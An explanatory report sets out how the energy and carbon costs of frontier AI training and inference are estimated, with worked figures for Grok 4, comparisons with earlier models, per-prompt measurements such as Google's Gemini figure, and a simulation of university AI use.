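# The energy and carbon costs of frontier AI compute, set against carbon budgets and electricity access in the Global South

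## What is being measured, and in what units?

Data centres, which are buildings full of computers, use electricity first to create artificial intelligence (AI) models and then to run them when people make requests. Most power grids still get some of their electricity from coal or gas, which release carbon dioxide (CO2) when burned. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which developers usually train with the most computation.

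Climate targets limit how much more CO2 the world can emit, and hundreds of millions of people have no electricity. Most of them live in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Estimates of how much AI matters relative to either problem vary enormously. Some of this variation reflects real disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from people comparing a chip with a building, a chatbot message with a world total, or a rate with an amount.

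### Power and energy

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device draws electricity, and a watt-hour (Wh) is a unit of energy, the amount it draws over time. *Measuring electricity*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 Wh in five hours. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, is 1,000 Wh. Megawatt-hours, gigawatt-hours and terawatt-hours (TWh) are each a thousand times larger than the unit before, so 1 TWh is a billion kWh.

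Power stations and data centres have a capacity in watts, the most they can produce or draw. The energy they produce or consume depends on how much of that capacity they use and for how long. A typical nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt (GW), according to Mueller's *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (2021), and at full output through all 8,760 hours of a year it would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The U.S. Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024) equates 1 GW to 294 average land-based wind turbines. Because the wind does not always blow, American turbines averaged 36% of their capacity in 2022, according to the notes to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator*. At that rate the 294 turbines would generate about 3.2 TWh a year, well under half as much as the reactor.

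Power capacity can overstate how much energy AI uses in a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that powering all the AI chips that major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, which would come to 263 TWh if drawn continuously for a year. But AI-focused data centres, those built mainly around AI chips, used about 155 TWh in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on the International Energy Agency (IEA). The figures differ partly because chips sold late in the year ran for only part of it, and because large AI sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI's survey.

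Some reference points help with numbers of this size. The EPA estimates that charging a phone takes about 19 Wh. The average American home used 12,194 kWh of electricity in 2022. The EIA puts US generation in 2025 at about 4,429 TWh, and Our World in Data puts world generation at 31,800 TWh.

| Quantity | Electricity | Roughly the same as |
|---|---|---|
| Charging one phone | 19 Wh | a 40-watt bulb for half an hour |
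| One American home for a year | 12,194 kWh | 640,000 phone charges |
| One terawatt-hour | 1 billion kWh | 82,000 American homes for a year |
| A 1 GW plant at full output for a year | 8.76 TWh | 720,000 American homes for a year |
| US generation, 2025 | 4,429 TWh | 500 such plants |
| World generation, 2025 | 31,800 TWh | 3,600 such plants |

The amount of electricity a household is said to use varies by country and by method of calculation. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* gives 10,791 kWh for 2022, the same year as the EPA's figure. The two differ because the EIA divides utility sales by the number of customers, while the EPA divides household consumption by the number of homes. IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, an overview page, equates a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre with 100,000 households, which works out at 8,760 kWh each. By the EPA's figure, the same data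 centre equals about 72,000 American homes.

### Training, inference and AI chips

Training is the computation that produces a model from data, before anyone uses it. The model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, it would take about 400 million years to do that many.

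Developers use AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), to finish the work in a reasonable time. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions quickly, while a GPU does many simple multiplications and additions at once, totaling trillions per second. A training run can use hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Inference is the computation a trained model does each time it responds to a request. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical chatbot response takes about 100 trillion calculations. By that count, one frontier training run takes as many calculations as a trillion responses. Training is therefore a large, one-time computation, while inference is a small one repeated for as long as people use the model.

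The final training run is also only the last step in making a model. The company first runs experiments, tries approaches that fail and trains models it never releases, and Ostrovsky reports that this work uses many times as much computation as final runs do. "The energy used to train" a model may refer to the last run or the whole development programme, and the two figures can differ several-fold.

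Comparisons with daily life can be defensible and still leave very different impressions, depending on whether they count all energy or only household electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, used 0.31 TWh of electricity. Ostrovsky compares this to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans needs for a year. That is about 77,500 kWh per person, which makes sense only if it includes all the energy used to support an American's life, including petrol, heating fuel and industry. If only household electricity is counted, 0.31 TWh would supply about 25,000 American homes for a year.

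### From the chip to the whole building

Chips must exchange data constantly during training and inference, so engineers pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, holds 72 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat. In modern facilities, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates beside the chips and passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The cooling system's pumps, fans and chillers also use electricity.

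By Epoch AI's estimates, GPUs account for roughly 41% of the power a frontier data centre draws at peak operation. If the GPUs draw 100 MW, the other equipment in their servers, such as ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips, multiplies the total by 1.53, to 153 MW. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply it by 1.14, to about 174 MW. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion multiply it by 1.4, to about 244 MW. Epoch AI took the server and network factors from the specifications of one Nvidia system, the GB200, so real sites will differ.

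According to *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's 2025 report, servers use about 60% of the electricity in modern data centres, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% in efficient facilities run by the largest technology companies to more than 30% in some data centres that businesses run for themselves.

The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. The Green Grid's *PUE*, a glossary entry from an industry group, gives the example of a facility whose overhead equals its computing load, for a PUE of 2.0. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 in its latest industry survey, or 1.36 when larger facilities are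 given more weight, and 1.3 or lower at many new sites. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports 1.09 for the company's own data centres in 2025. For every 100 kWh of computing, the average surveyed facility uses 152 kWh in total, and Google's average facility uses 109 kWh.

PUE compares a building's power draw with that of all its computing equipment, which includes the other server parts and the network switches as well as the GPUs. The building in the example above therefore has a PUE of only 1.4, even though it draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs. Multiplying the GPUs' power rating by PUE alone gives 140 MW, while the full total is 244 MW. PUE also does not measure whether the computing itself is efficient, so a facility with wasteful software can have an excellent score.

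### Four quantities that people confuse

Headlines about "AI's electricity" refer to at least four different quantities. The largest is the consumption of all data centres, which also handle email, video streaming, online banking and other online services. The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, covers all data centres. So does the figure of less than 1% of global CO2 emissions, which Ostrovsky takes from the agency's 2025 report. AI accounts for only part of each figure.

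AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of that 485, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data treats this as the best available figure for AI as a whole, but warns that AI-focused and ordinary data centres can't always be clearly separated. Some AI work runs in ordinary data centres. AI also includes systems that forecast the weather or sort photographs, so even a perfect count of AI's electricity would cover more than chatbots or frontier models.

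Published figures for frontier models usually cover one model, and often one training run. For example, training Grok 4 used an estimated 0.31 TWh, about 0.2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The estimate comes from outside the company, since companies rarely publish the energy used in training, and it excludes the energy used to run the model for users.

Finally, energy use can be measured per prompt, in fractions of a watt-hour. Google reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini model. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Neither figure covers heavier work, such as that of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. An agent may use around 50 Wh on one request that involves extended reasoning, according to an IEA estimate cited by Our World in Data.

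Because of this spread, multiplying the energy use of a median prompt by the number of prompts does not give the world total. A small number of very heavy requests can dominate the total without changing the median. The IEA calculates in its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. A chatbot message can therefore use very little electricity even though AI's total use is large and rising.

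### From electricity to carbon

Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2 equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. "Equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases, such as methane, count as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. The conversion takes one line:

1,000 kWh × 394 g per kWh = 394,000 g, or 394 kg

The EPA's average for US electricity in 2022 was 394 grams of CO2 per kWh, counting no other greenhouse gases and allowing for electricity lost on power lines. At that rate, the 12,194 kWh an average American home uses in a year produces about 4.8 tonnes of CO2.

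Emissions per kWh of electricity vary greatly by location. Before line losses, the EPA's figures work out to 125 g per kWh in upstate New York and 715 g on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, with a national average of 373 g. The same computation would cause almost six times as many emissions on Oahu as in upstate New York.

These are averages over all the power stations on a grid. For electricity that people save, the EPA instead uses a marginal rate, which covers only the plants that operators turn up or down as demand changes. The national marginal rate is 637 g per kWh before losses. It is debatable which rate suits a new data centre. A data centre increases demand, just as saving electricity reduces it, which favours the marginal rate. But it will also run for years, long enough for utilities to build new plants, which may be cleaner or dirtier than the ones that respond to demand today.

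### Carbon budgets, access and three comparisons

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that humanity can still emit with a stated probability of keeping global warming within a stated limit, such as 1.5°C. It is a single total for all future years, so each year's emissions reduce what is left.

Electricity access means having at least a basic household supply, under the definition agencies use to track Sustainable Development Goal 7, the UN's goal of affordable modern energy for everyone. By that definition, 655 million people lack access, and a family with a few lamps and a phone charger can count the same as a family with air conditioning.

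The scale of AI's electricity use can be judged against total emissions, a carbon budget or unmet need for power, and each comparison needs its own unit. The first compares CO2 emissions from AI with those from everything else, in tonnes a year. The second compares AI's emissions, added up over a period of years, with a budget that is a fixed number of tonnes. Its result depends on the period, the temperature limit and whether the budget is the world's or one country's share. The third compares, in kilowatt-hours, the electricity AI uses with the electricity that people with little or none would need to reach a chosen level of supply.

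## How much energy does it take to train a frontier model?

Outside researchers estimate the electricity a training run used from the number of chips and how long they ran. The usual calculation multiplies five terms:

chip-hours × rated power × other hardware × PUE × average load = electricity

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. Rated power is the most a chip should draw. Of the next two terms, the first adds the electricity used by the rest of the servers and the network, and the second adds the electricity used for cooling and power conversion. Average load is a fraction below one because chips draw less than their maximum for much of a run. Multiplying the electricity by its carbon intensity gives the emissions.

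If the developer has not disclosed the chip-hours, researchers can estimate them from the number of calculations in the training run. For language models, *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it trains on). Dividing the result by the chip's speed gives the chip-hours. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can do about 312 trillion calculations a second. If it averaged 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 calculations would take about 220 million chip-hours. The 40% is only for illustration, and at 20% the hours would double.

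### Working through Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is unusually useful because it gives every input. It starts from 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, which is equivalent to running 100,000 chips for about 102 days. Epoch AI assumes xAI used a version of the H100 rated at 700 watts.

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| 246 million H100-hours × 700 W | 172 GWh |
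| × 2.03 for other hardware | 350 GWh |
| × 1.2 for cooling and power conversion (PUE) | 419 GWh |
| × 0.75 for average load | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI rounds the result to 310 GWh. The factors of 2.03 and 1.2 multiply the chips' power by a total of 2.44. Epoch AI's breakdown of a frontier data centre uses the same overall factor but splits it differently between computing equipment and cooling.

xAI trained the model at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which seems to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time. Epoch AI assumes 0.49 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh for natural gas, which gives about 154,000 tonnes.

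The chip-hours are much less certain than the chip's power rating, which is a published specification, or the 0.75, which comes from data on how much power real training runs draw. Epoch AI estimated the chip-hours from what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. Much of this rests on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. The electricity and emissions estimates are proportional to the chip-hours, so if the true number of hours was half as large, both estimates should be halved.

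Electricity was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run cost about $490 million and assumes a power price of 8 to 20 cents per kWh. At those prices, 310 GWh would cost $25–62 million, or 5–13% of the total. A developer facing these costs has much more reason to keep expensive chips busy than to save power.

### Why Stanford's figure is half as large

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates the emissions from the same run at 72,816 tonnes. That precision is misleading because the figure is also an outside estimate, made with a much simpler method.

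Stanford used ML CO2 Impact, an online calculator that Lacoste and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019). It multiplies hours of chip use by the chip's rated power and the carbon intensity of the region's electricity. According to the appendix to the Stanford HAI report, the team used the A100 in place of newer chips such as the H100, left out idle infrastructure, and chose the region based on where a model's developers work rather than where the data centre is.

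The appendix does not list the inputs for Grok 4, but they can be inferred from the total. At the A100's rated power of 400 watts, 492 million hours and 0.37 kg per kWh give exactly 72,816 tonnes. The hours are exactly twice Epoch AI's figure, and 0.37 kg is very close to the average for US electricity. At the same power and carbon intensity, Stanford's figure of 59,200 tonnes for Grok 3 corresponds to exactly 400 million hours. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The doubling may come from counting each H100-hour as two hours on the slower A100, though the appendix doesn't mention such a conversion.

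| | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 492 million |
| Rated power | 700 W | 400 W |
| Chips' electricity at full power | 172 GWh | 197 GWh |
| Other hardware, cooling and average load | × 1.83 | left out |
| Total electricity | 315 GWh | 197 GWh |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg per kWh | 0.37 kg per kWh |
| Emissions | 154,000 tonnes | 72,816 tonnes |

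If this reconstruction is right, the older chip and the doubled hours nearly cancel out, and Stanford assumes slightly more electricity for the chips than Epoch AI does. The gap then comes from Epoch AI's allowances for other hardware, cooling and load, which raise its figure by a factor of 1.83, and from assuming gas instead of average grid power, which raises it by another factor of 1.32.

On both points, Epoch AI's assumptions are closer to how the run happened. Servers and cooling systems use power, and the turbines in Memphis burned gas regardless of where xAI's researchers worked. Stanford's figure is therefore best read as a low estimate. The number of chip-hours is still uncertain, however. If xAI did use 492 million H100-hours, Epoch AI's other inputs would put emissions at about 308,000 tonnes.

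A twofold disagreement is fairly normal for this kind of estimate. Wang and colleagues tested their method on 292 models whose developers had disclosed their training emissions. After they excluded the most extreme results, about 74% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value and 82% were within a factor of three. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they estimated emissions of 8,176 tonnes, compared with the disclosed 8,930. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they estimated 1,010 tonnes, compared with 1,900.

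### Four airliners or 29,500 homes

Ostrovsky's comparison of the training run to a town of 4,000 Americans makes the run look small because it counts all the energy the residents use. Epoch AI divides yearly US energy consumption by 340 million people to get about 81,000 kWh per person.

That comparison also sets electricity against fuel. The national total includes all the energy in the coal and gas that power stations burn, much of which escapes as heat, while the 310 GWh counts only electricity. A simple gas turbine typically loses more than half of its fuel's energy, so if both sides counted fuel, the town would have at least 8,000 people. The emissions also suggest a larger town, since 154,000 tonnes of CO2 is the annual footprint of about 10,800 Americans at Epoch AI's figure of 14.3 tonnes each.

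The training run's 310 GWh would supply about 29,500 US homes for a year, based on the average of 10,500 kWh per household in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*. At the EPA's higher figure for household use, it would supply 25,000. The run's CO2 emissions equal those of only about four Boeing airliners over a year, at the 40,000 tonnes per plane that Epoch AI's figures imply.

Stanford HAI's report says the 72,816 tonnes are more than an average car emits in its lifetime, which it gives as 63 tons. This greatly understates the difference, since the run's emissions equal the lifetime emissions of more than 1,100 such cars.

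### From five cars to Grok 4

The car comparison goes back to 2019, when Emma Strubell and colleagues published one of the first estimates of the energy needed to train language models. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, they added up the power drawn by graphics chips, ordinary processors and memory, then adjusted for power usage effectiveness (PUE). Their best-known result was that one project could emit as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes.

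*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this figure refers to a full neural architecture search, an automated process that tries out many possible designs, though people often repeat it as the emissions from training one AI model. A single training run emitted far less. Stanford estimates that training BERT-Large, a leading language model of 2018, emitted 2.6 tonnes, about 4% of one car's lifetime emissions.

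In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues reported that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. For the same run, Stanford gives 588 tonnes and *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi et al., 2026), a paper from Amazon researchers, gives 502. The gap between 502 and 552 is what one would expect if the lower figure left out data-centre overhead (a PUE of 1.1).

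The emissions estimate for BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained in France in 2022, depends heavily on what is counted. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues calculated that the final training run emitted 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if they counted only the power the chips drew while working, and 50.5 tonnes if they also included idle equipment and hardware manufacturing. According to Bashir and colleagues, the chips' working power was only 54.5% of the system's total consumption. Idle servers accounted for 32% and shared infrastructure for the rest.

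BLOOM's emissions were low mostly because France's electricity is low-carbon, at 57 grams of CO2 per kWh, compared with 429 for the grid that supplied GPT-3. GPT-3 used about three times as much electricity as BLOOM but emitted about 22 times as much CO2. A model's emissions are therefore a poor guide to how efficiently it was trained unless its electricity use is also reported.

| Model | Year | Training emissions, tonnes | Basis |
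|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 552 | reported in 2021 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 24.7 or 50.5 | study by Luccioni and colleagues |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2024 | 597 | Stanford HAI's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 | disclosed figure |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 or 154,000 | Stanford HAI's and Epoch AI's estimates |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 240 times as much electricity as training GPT-3 had five years earlier. Not every strong model fits that trend. Stanford's estimate for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, is about a fifteenth of its figure for Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year.

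A few very large runs dominate the total. Wang and colleagues estimate that training 5,227 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, emitted about 60,000 tonnes in total, give or take 24,000. Both estimates for Grok 4 alone exceed that central figure, and Epoch AI's is more than two and a half times as large.

### Experiments and failed runs

All these figures, apart from the architecture search, cover a final training run and leave out the experiments and failed runs before it. Ostrovsky reports Epoch AI's estimates that the final run accounted for less than 25% of research and development computing at each of three companies, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

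If the final run uses less than a quarter of the energy for a model's development, the whole programme uses more than four times as much as the run. xAI is not among the three companies, but if the final run's share was 25%, developing Grok 4 would have used about 1.2 TWh, compared with 0.31 TWh for the run alone. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measures the shares by spending on computing, not by energy, and a company's experiments may benefit several models at once.

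The final training run's share of a project's total emissions varies widely. Bashir and colleagues report that it was 37% for BLOOM, about half for OLMo, an open language model, and only 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new lab built from scratch. They attribute the differences largely to novelty, since a familiar design needs fewer preliminary experiments. On these figures, a project's total emissions are about two to 25 times those of its final run.

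It is also increasingly hard to say when training ends. Companies keep adjusting models after release through safety training, user feedback and periodic updates, all of which take more computing. There is no standard for whether an update counts as part of the original model's training or as a new model.

### Models of 2026 and the forecast for 2030

Public information about training runs has become scarcer as the runs have grown. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (September 2026) reports that developers have not disclosed the training computation, energy or emissions of several recent frontier models. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they train some of their largest models, a figure needed along with the number of chips to calculate chip-hours. The newest model in Stanford's list of emissions is Grok 4, from July 2025.

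Epoch AI found that the power needed for the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year and had passed 100 MW by the time of its 2025 analysis. Grok 4 fits this trend, since 310 GWh spread over 100 days is an average of 129 MW. Epoch AI also expects runs to get 10–20% longer each year. If both trends continue, a run one year after Grok 4 would use roughly 750–820 GWh, though a particular model from 2026 could be well above or below that range.

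Epoch AI produced a forecast for 2030 with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US organisation that does research for the electricity industry. It combines three trends:

- The computation used in frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year.
- The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year.
- Training runs, which used to lengthen by 26–50% a year, lengthen by only 10–20%, because companies don't want to spend much more than 100 days on a model that rivals may soon overtake.

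A training run of a given size needs less power if it uses more efficient chips or takes longer. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 40% and duration 15%, the power required grows about 2.8-fold a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15). Allowing for uncertainty in each trend, Epoch AI and EPRI expect power to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, which would bring the largest single run to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030.

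A 100-day training run would use 9.6 TWh if it drew 4 GW, and 38 TWh if it drew 16 GW. That is about 30 to 125 times as much as training Grok 4 did, and 6–25% of what all the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025, though those data centres would also be using much more by 2030.

The lower end of the range looks more plausible than the upper end. Companies have already announced data centres of several gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year. But the forecast does not model whether anyone could supply 16 GW to one training run. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky. Developers could split a run between distant sites to get around this limit, as Google DeepMind has already done. They might also run out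 of money first, since Epoch AI expects the upfront cost of the largest models to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, especially after 2030. And if companies won't let runs get much longer, they may train with less computation than the trend implies instead of building larger clusters to compensate.

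## How much energy does it take to run a frontier model?

Recent estimates of the electricity a major chatbot uses for a short answer mostly fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, enough to run a 40-watt bulb for 22 to 38 seconds. A coding task given to an AI agent can use several hundred times as much, but there is much less evidence on such tasks.

### What happens when a model answers

A model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Generating the answer usually takes most of the energy. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations.

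Data centres spread this energy over many users' requests by handling them together, which is called batching. The chips fetch the parameters once and use them to write the next token of every answer in the batch.

At Microsoft, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimate the energy of a response from the speed of a whole server:

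server power × PUE ÷ tokens per second × output tokens = energy per response

One estimate assumes that a server with eight H100 chips typically draws about 7.1 kW, 70% of its maximum. Suppose it generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its users. Each token then takes 3.1 joules (a joule is one watt for one second), or 3.7 joules with a PUE of 1.2. A 300-token answer takes about 1,100 joules, or 0.31 Wh. If the server had few requests to batch and generated only 230 tokens a second at the same power, the answer would take ten times as much energy.

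In a comparison by Oviedo and colleagues, the energy use of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B comes to 1.01 Wh per response in a benchmark that ran requests one at a time, and 0.04 Wh in one that imitated a busy commercial service. Batching, which means processing many requests together, may not explain the whole gap, since the first test also lacked the specialised software that commercial services use.

Larger models need more energy per token. Each token takes roughly two calculations per parameter, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for judging AI systems by their energy use per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for ChatGPT assumed 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token answer. That works out to 100 trillion calculations, the figure Ostrovsky cites for a typical response.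 Oviedo and colleagues put a standard answer at 0.09 Wh for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.39 Wh for the 405-billion-parameter version.

Output length matters at least as much. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and these use energy even though the user often doesn't see them. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median output from 300 tokens to 5,000, their median estimate for large models rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Even that is probably low, because they assumed servers don't slow down further as outputs grow beyond 4,000 tokens.

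Low energy use per token can therefore be a misleading guide to the energy a whole task takes. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares versions of a model compressed to different degrees. On one database task, the most compressed version used less energy per token than a less compressed one but more to finish the task.

### What the main figures count

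| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 0.24 Wh | measurement of the Gemini app, May 2025 | AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, cooling and power conversion |
| Google, 0.10 Wh | the same measurement | active AI chips only, in the most efficient data centres |
| OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | a blog post by its chief executive, June 2025 | not stated |
| Microsoft researchers, 0.31 Wh | simulation of large open models | busy servers, cooling and power conversion |
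| Epoch AI, 0.3 Wh | calculation for GPT-4o, 2025 | running the model |
| Epoch AI, 0.6 Wh | estimate for free chatbots, 2026 | running the model and a share of developing it |

Only Google's figures come from measurements of a live commercial service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini app and divided the energy by the number of prompts, which gave 0.24 Wh per prompt. AI chips account for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic for 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead for another 0.02 Wh. The total leaves out training, data storage, external networks and users' own devices.

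The 0.10 Wh figure is lower than the 0.14 Wh used by the chips alone because it covers only the most efficient 10% of data centres. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it to show what a typical benchmark would miss, and their full count is 2.4 times as high.

The Microsoft figure is a median from 10,000 simulated queries to models with more than 200 billion parameters, on servers assumed to be busy. For a whole fleet, Oviedo and colleagues add 31% to cover quiet hours, spare machines and networking. OpenAI's figure is for an "average" query, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not explain how the company calculated it. Epoch AI's later figure of 0.6 Wh includes some of the energy used in development, so the increase from 0.3 Wh doesn't show that chatbots became less efficient.

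*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same equipment. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer run from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a hundredfold range, but the five for standard versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or similar large services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The highest figure is a widely circulated 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query. Oviedo and colleagues reject it because it ignores batching. They object to the IEA's 2025 estimates for the same reason, and conclude that figures of this kind are 4 to 20 times too high.

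The five estimates agree, so 0.3 Wh is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary chatbot answer in 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five measurements would be, because three of them were modelled and one has no published method.

### Criticism of Google's measurement

Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* welcomes Google's paper as the first breakdown of a working global system but lists several gaps. The paper covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, which leaves out file analysis, image and video generation, AI answers in Google Search, and the models Google sells to other companies. Google also doesn't define a prompt precisely, and it doesn't publish energy per token or figures for its heaviest prompts, such as the energy use that only 1% of prompts exceed.

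Google's "median" is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, then ranked the models by that average rather than ranking individual prompts. The published figure is the average for the model that handles the prompt at the halfway point.

Suppose a light model answers 60% of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh and a heavy one answers the other 40% at 5 Wh. Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, while the average across all prompts would be 2.1 Wh. The heavy model could use twice as much energy without changing the published figure.

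Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so the mean is a poor guide to what a typical user does. That is a good reason to use a median to describe one prompt, but an estimate of total energy use has to include the energy-intensive prompts.

### Why the median times the number of prompts is too low

Total energy is the number of queries times the mean energy per query, which can be well above the median. At the median of 0.31 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues report, a billion queries would take 0.31 GWh, but they calculate that serving a billion queries a day takes 0.7 GWh. Their 31% allowance for running a fleet explains part of the gap, and the rest implies a mean about 1.7 times the median.

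*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models the electricity demand of AI use at Australian universities. The first part of the model calculates the energy of one request from its input and output tokens. It assumes Nvidia H200 servers and four possible AI model designs, based on open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The second part repeatedly simulates a year of use at a university with 20,000 students, randomly varying the number of users, their messages and the mix of tasks.

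| Type of request | Median, Wh | Mean, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 |
| All requests | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The heaviest 10% of requests use 58% of the electricity, and the heaviest 1% use 23%.

In the scenario for current use, students and staff send about 17.2 million messages a year. Multiplying that number by the overall median energy per message gives 5.1 MWh, but the full simulation gives 17.3 MWh, about 3.4 times as much. In a high-use scenario for 2030, the same calculation gives 19 MWh and the simulation gives 287 MWh, about 15 times as much.

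Three factors produce that 15-fold gap. The mean request uses 2.7 times as much energy as the median one. Each message leads to about 2.2 requests, because agents call the model again as they work. Those requests use about 2.6 times as much energy as the average request in the table, largely because agents feed documents and the results of earlier steps back into the model.

Garland and Heneghan assumed many of their inputs, including the mix of tasks, which they call illustrative, the number of agent calls and the level of use in 2030. They based current message numbers on reported use of ChatGPT, including at two American universities. Their model's speed estimates were within a factor of two of published benchmarks in 12 of the 13 cases that they had not used to adjust it. Nobody has measured a university's electricity use for AI in this way. Their estimates for 2030 range from 42 to 831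 MWh.

The direction of the error is much more certain than its size. Google's description of its own traffic supports the claim that a few prompts use much of the energy, and Oviedo and colleagues' simulation also puts mean energy per prompt well above the median. The factor of 15 is less certain because it depends on how people use agents, which account for 78% of the electricity in the 2030 scenario.

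### Reasoning, video and agents

The IEA says that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text tasks. Bahi's reference values, derived from published estimates, support this for video and agents, but by those values a typical reasoning answer uses only about 14 times as much energy as a short one.

| Task | Energy, Wh | Range, Wh | Multiple of a short answer |
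|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |

The figures in the lower rows are much less reliable. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. The video figure comes from open models making short clips at modest resolution, and the top of its range is 220 times the bottom. No company has published measurements for its own closed video models or agents.

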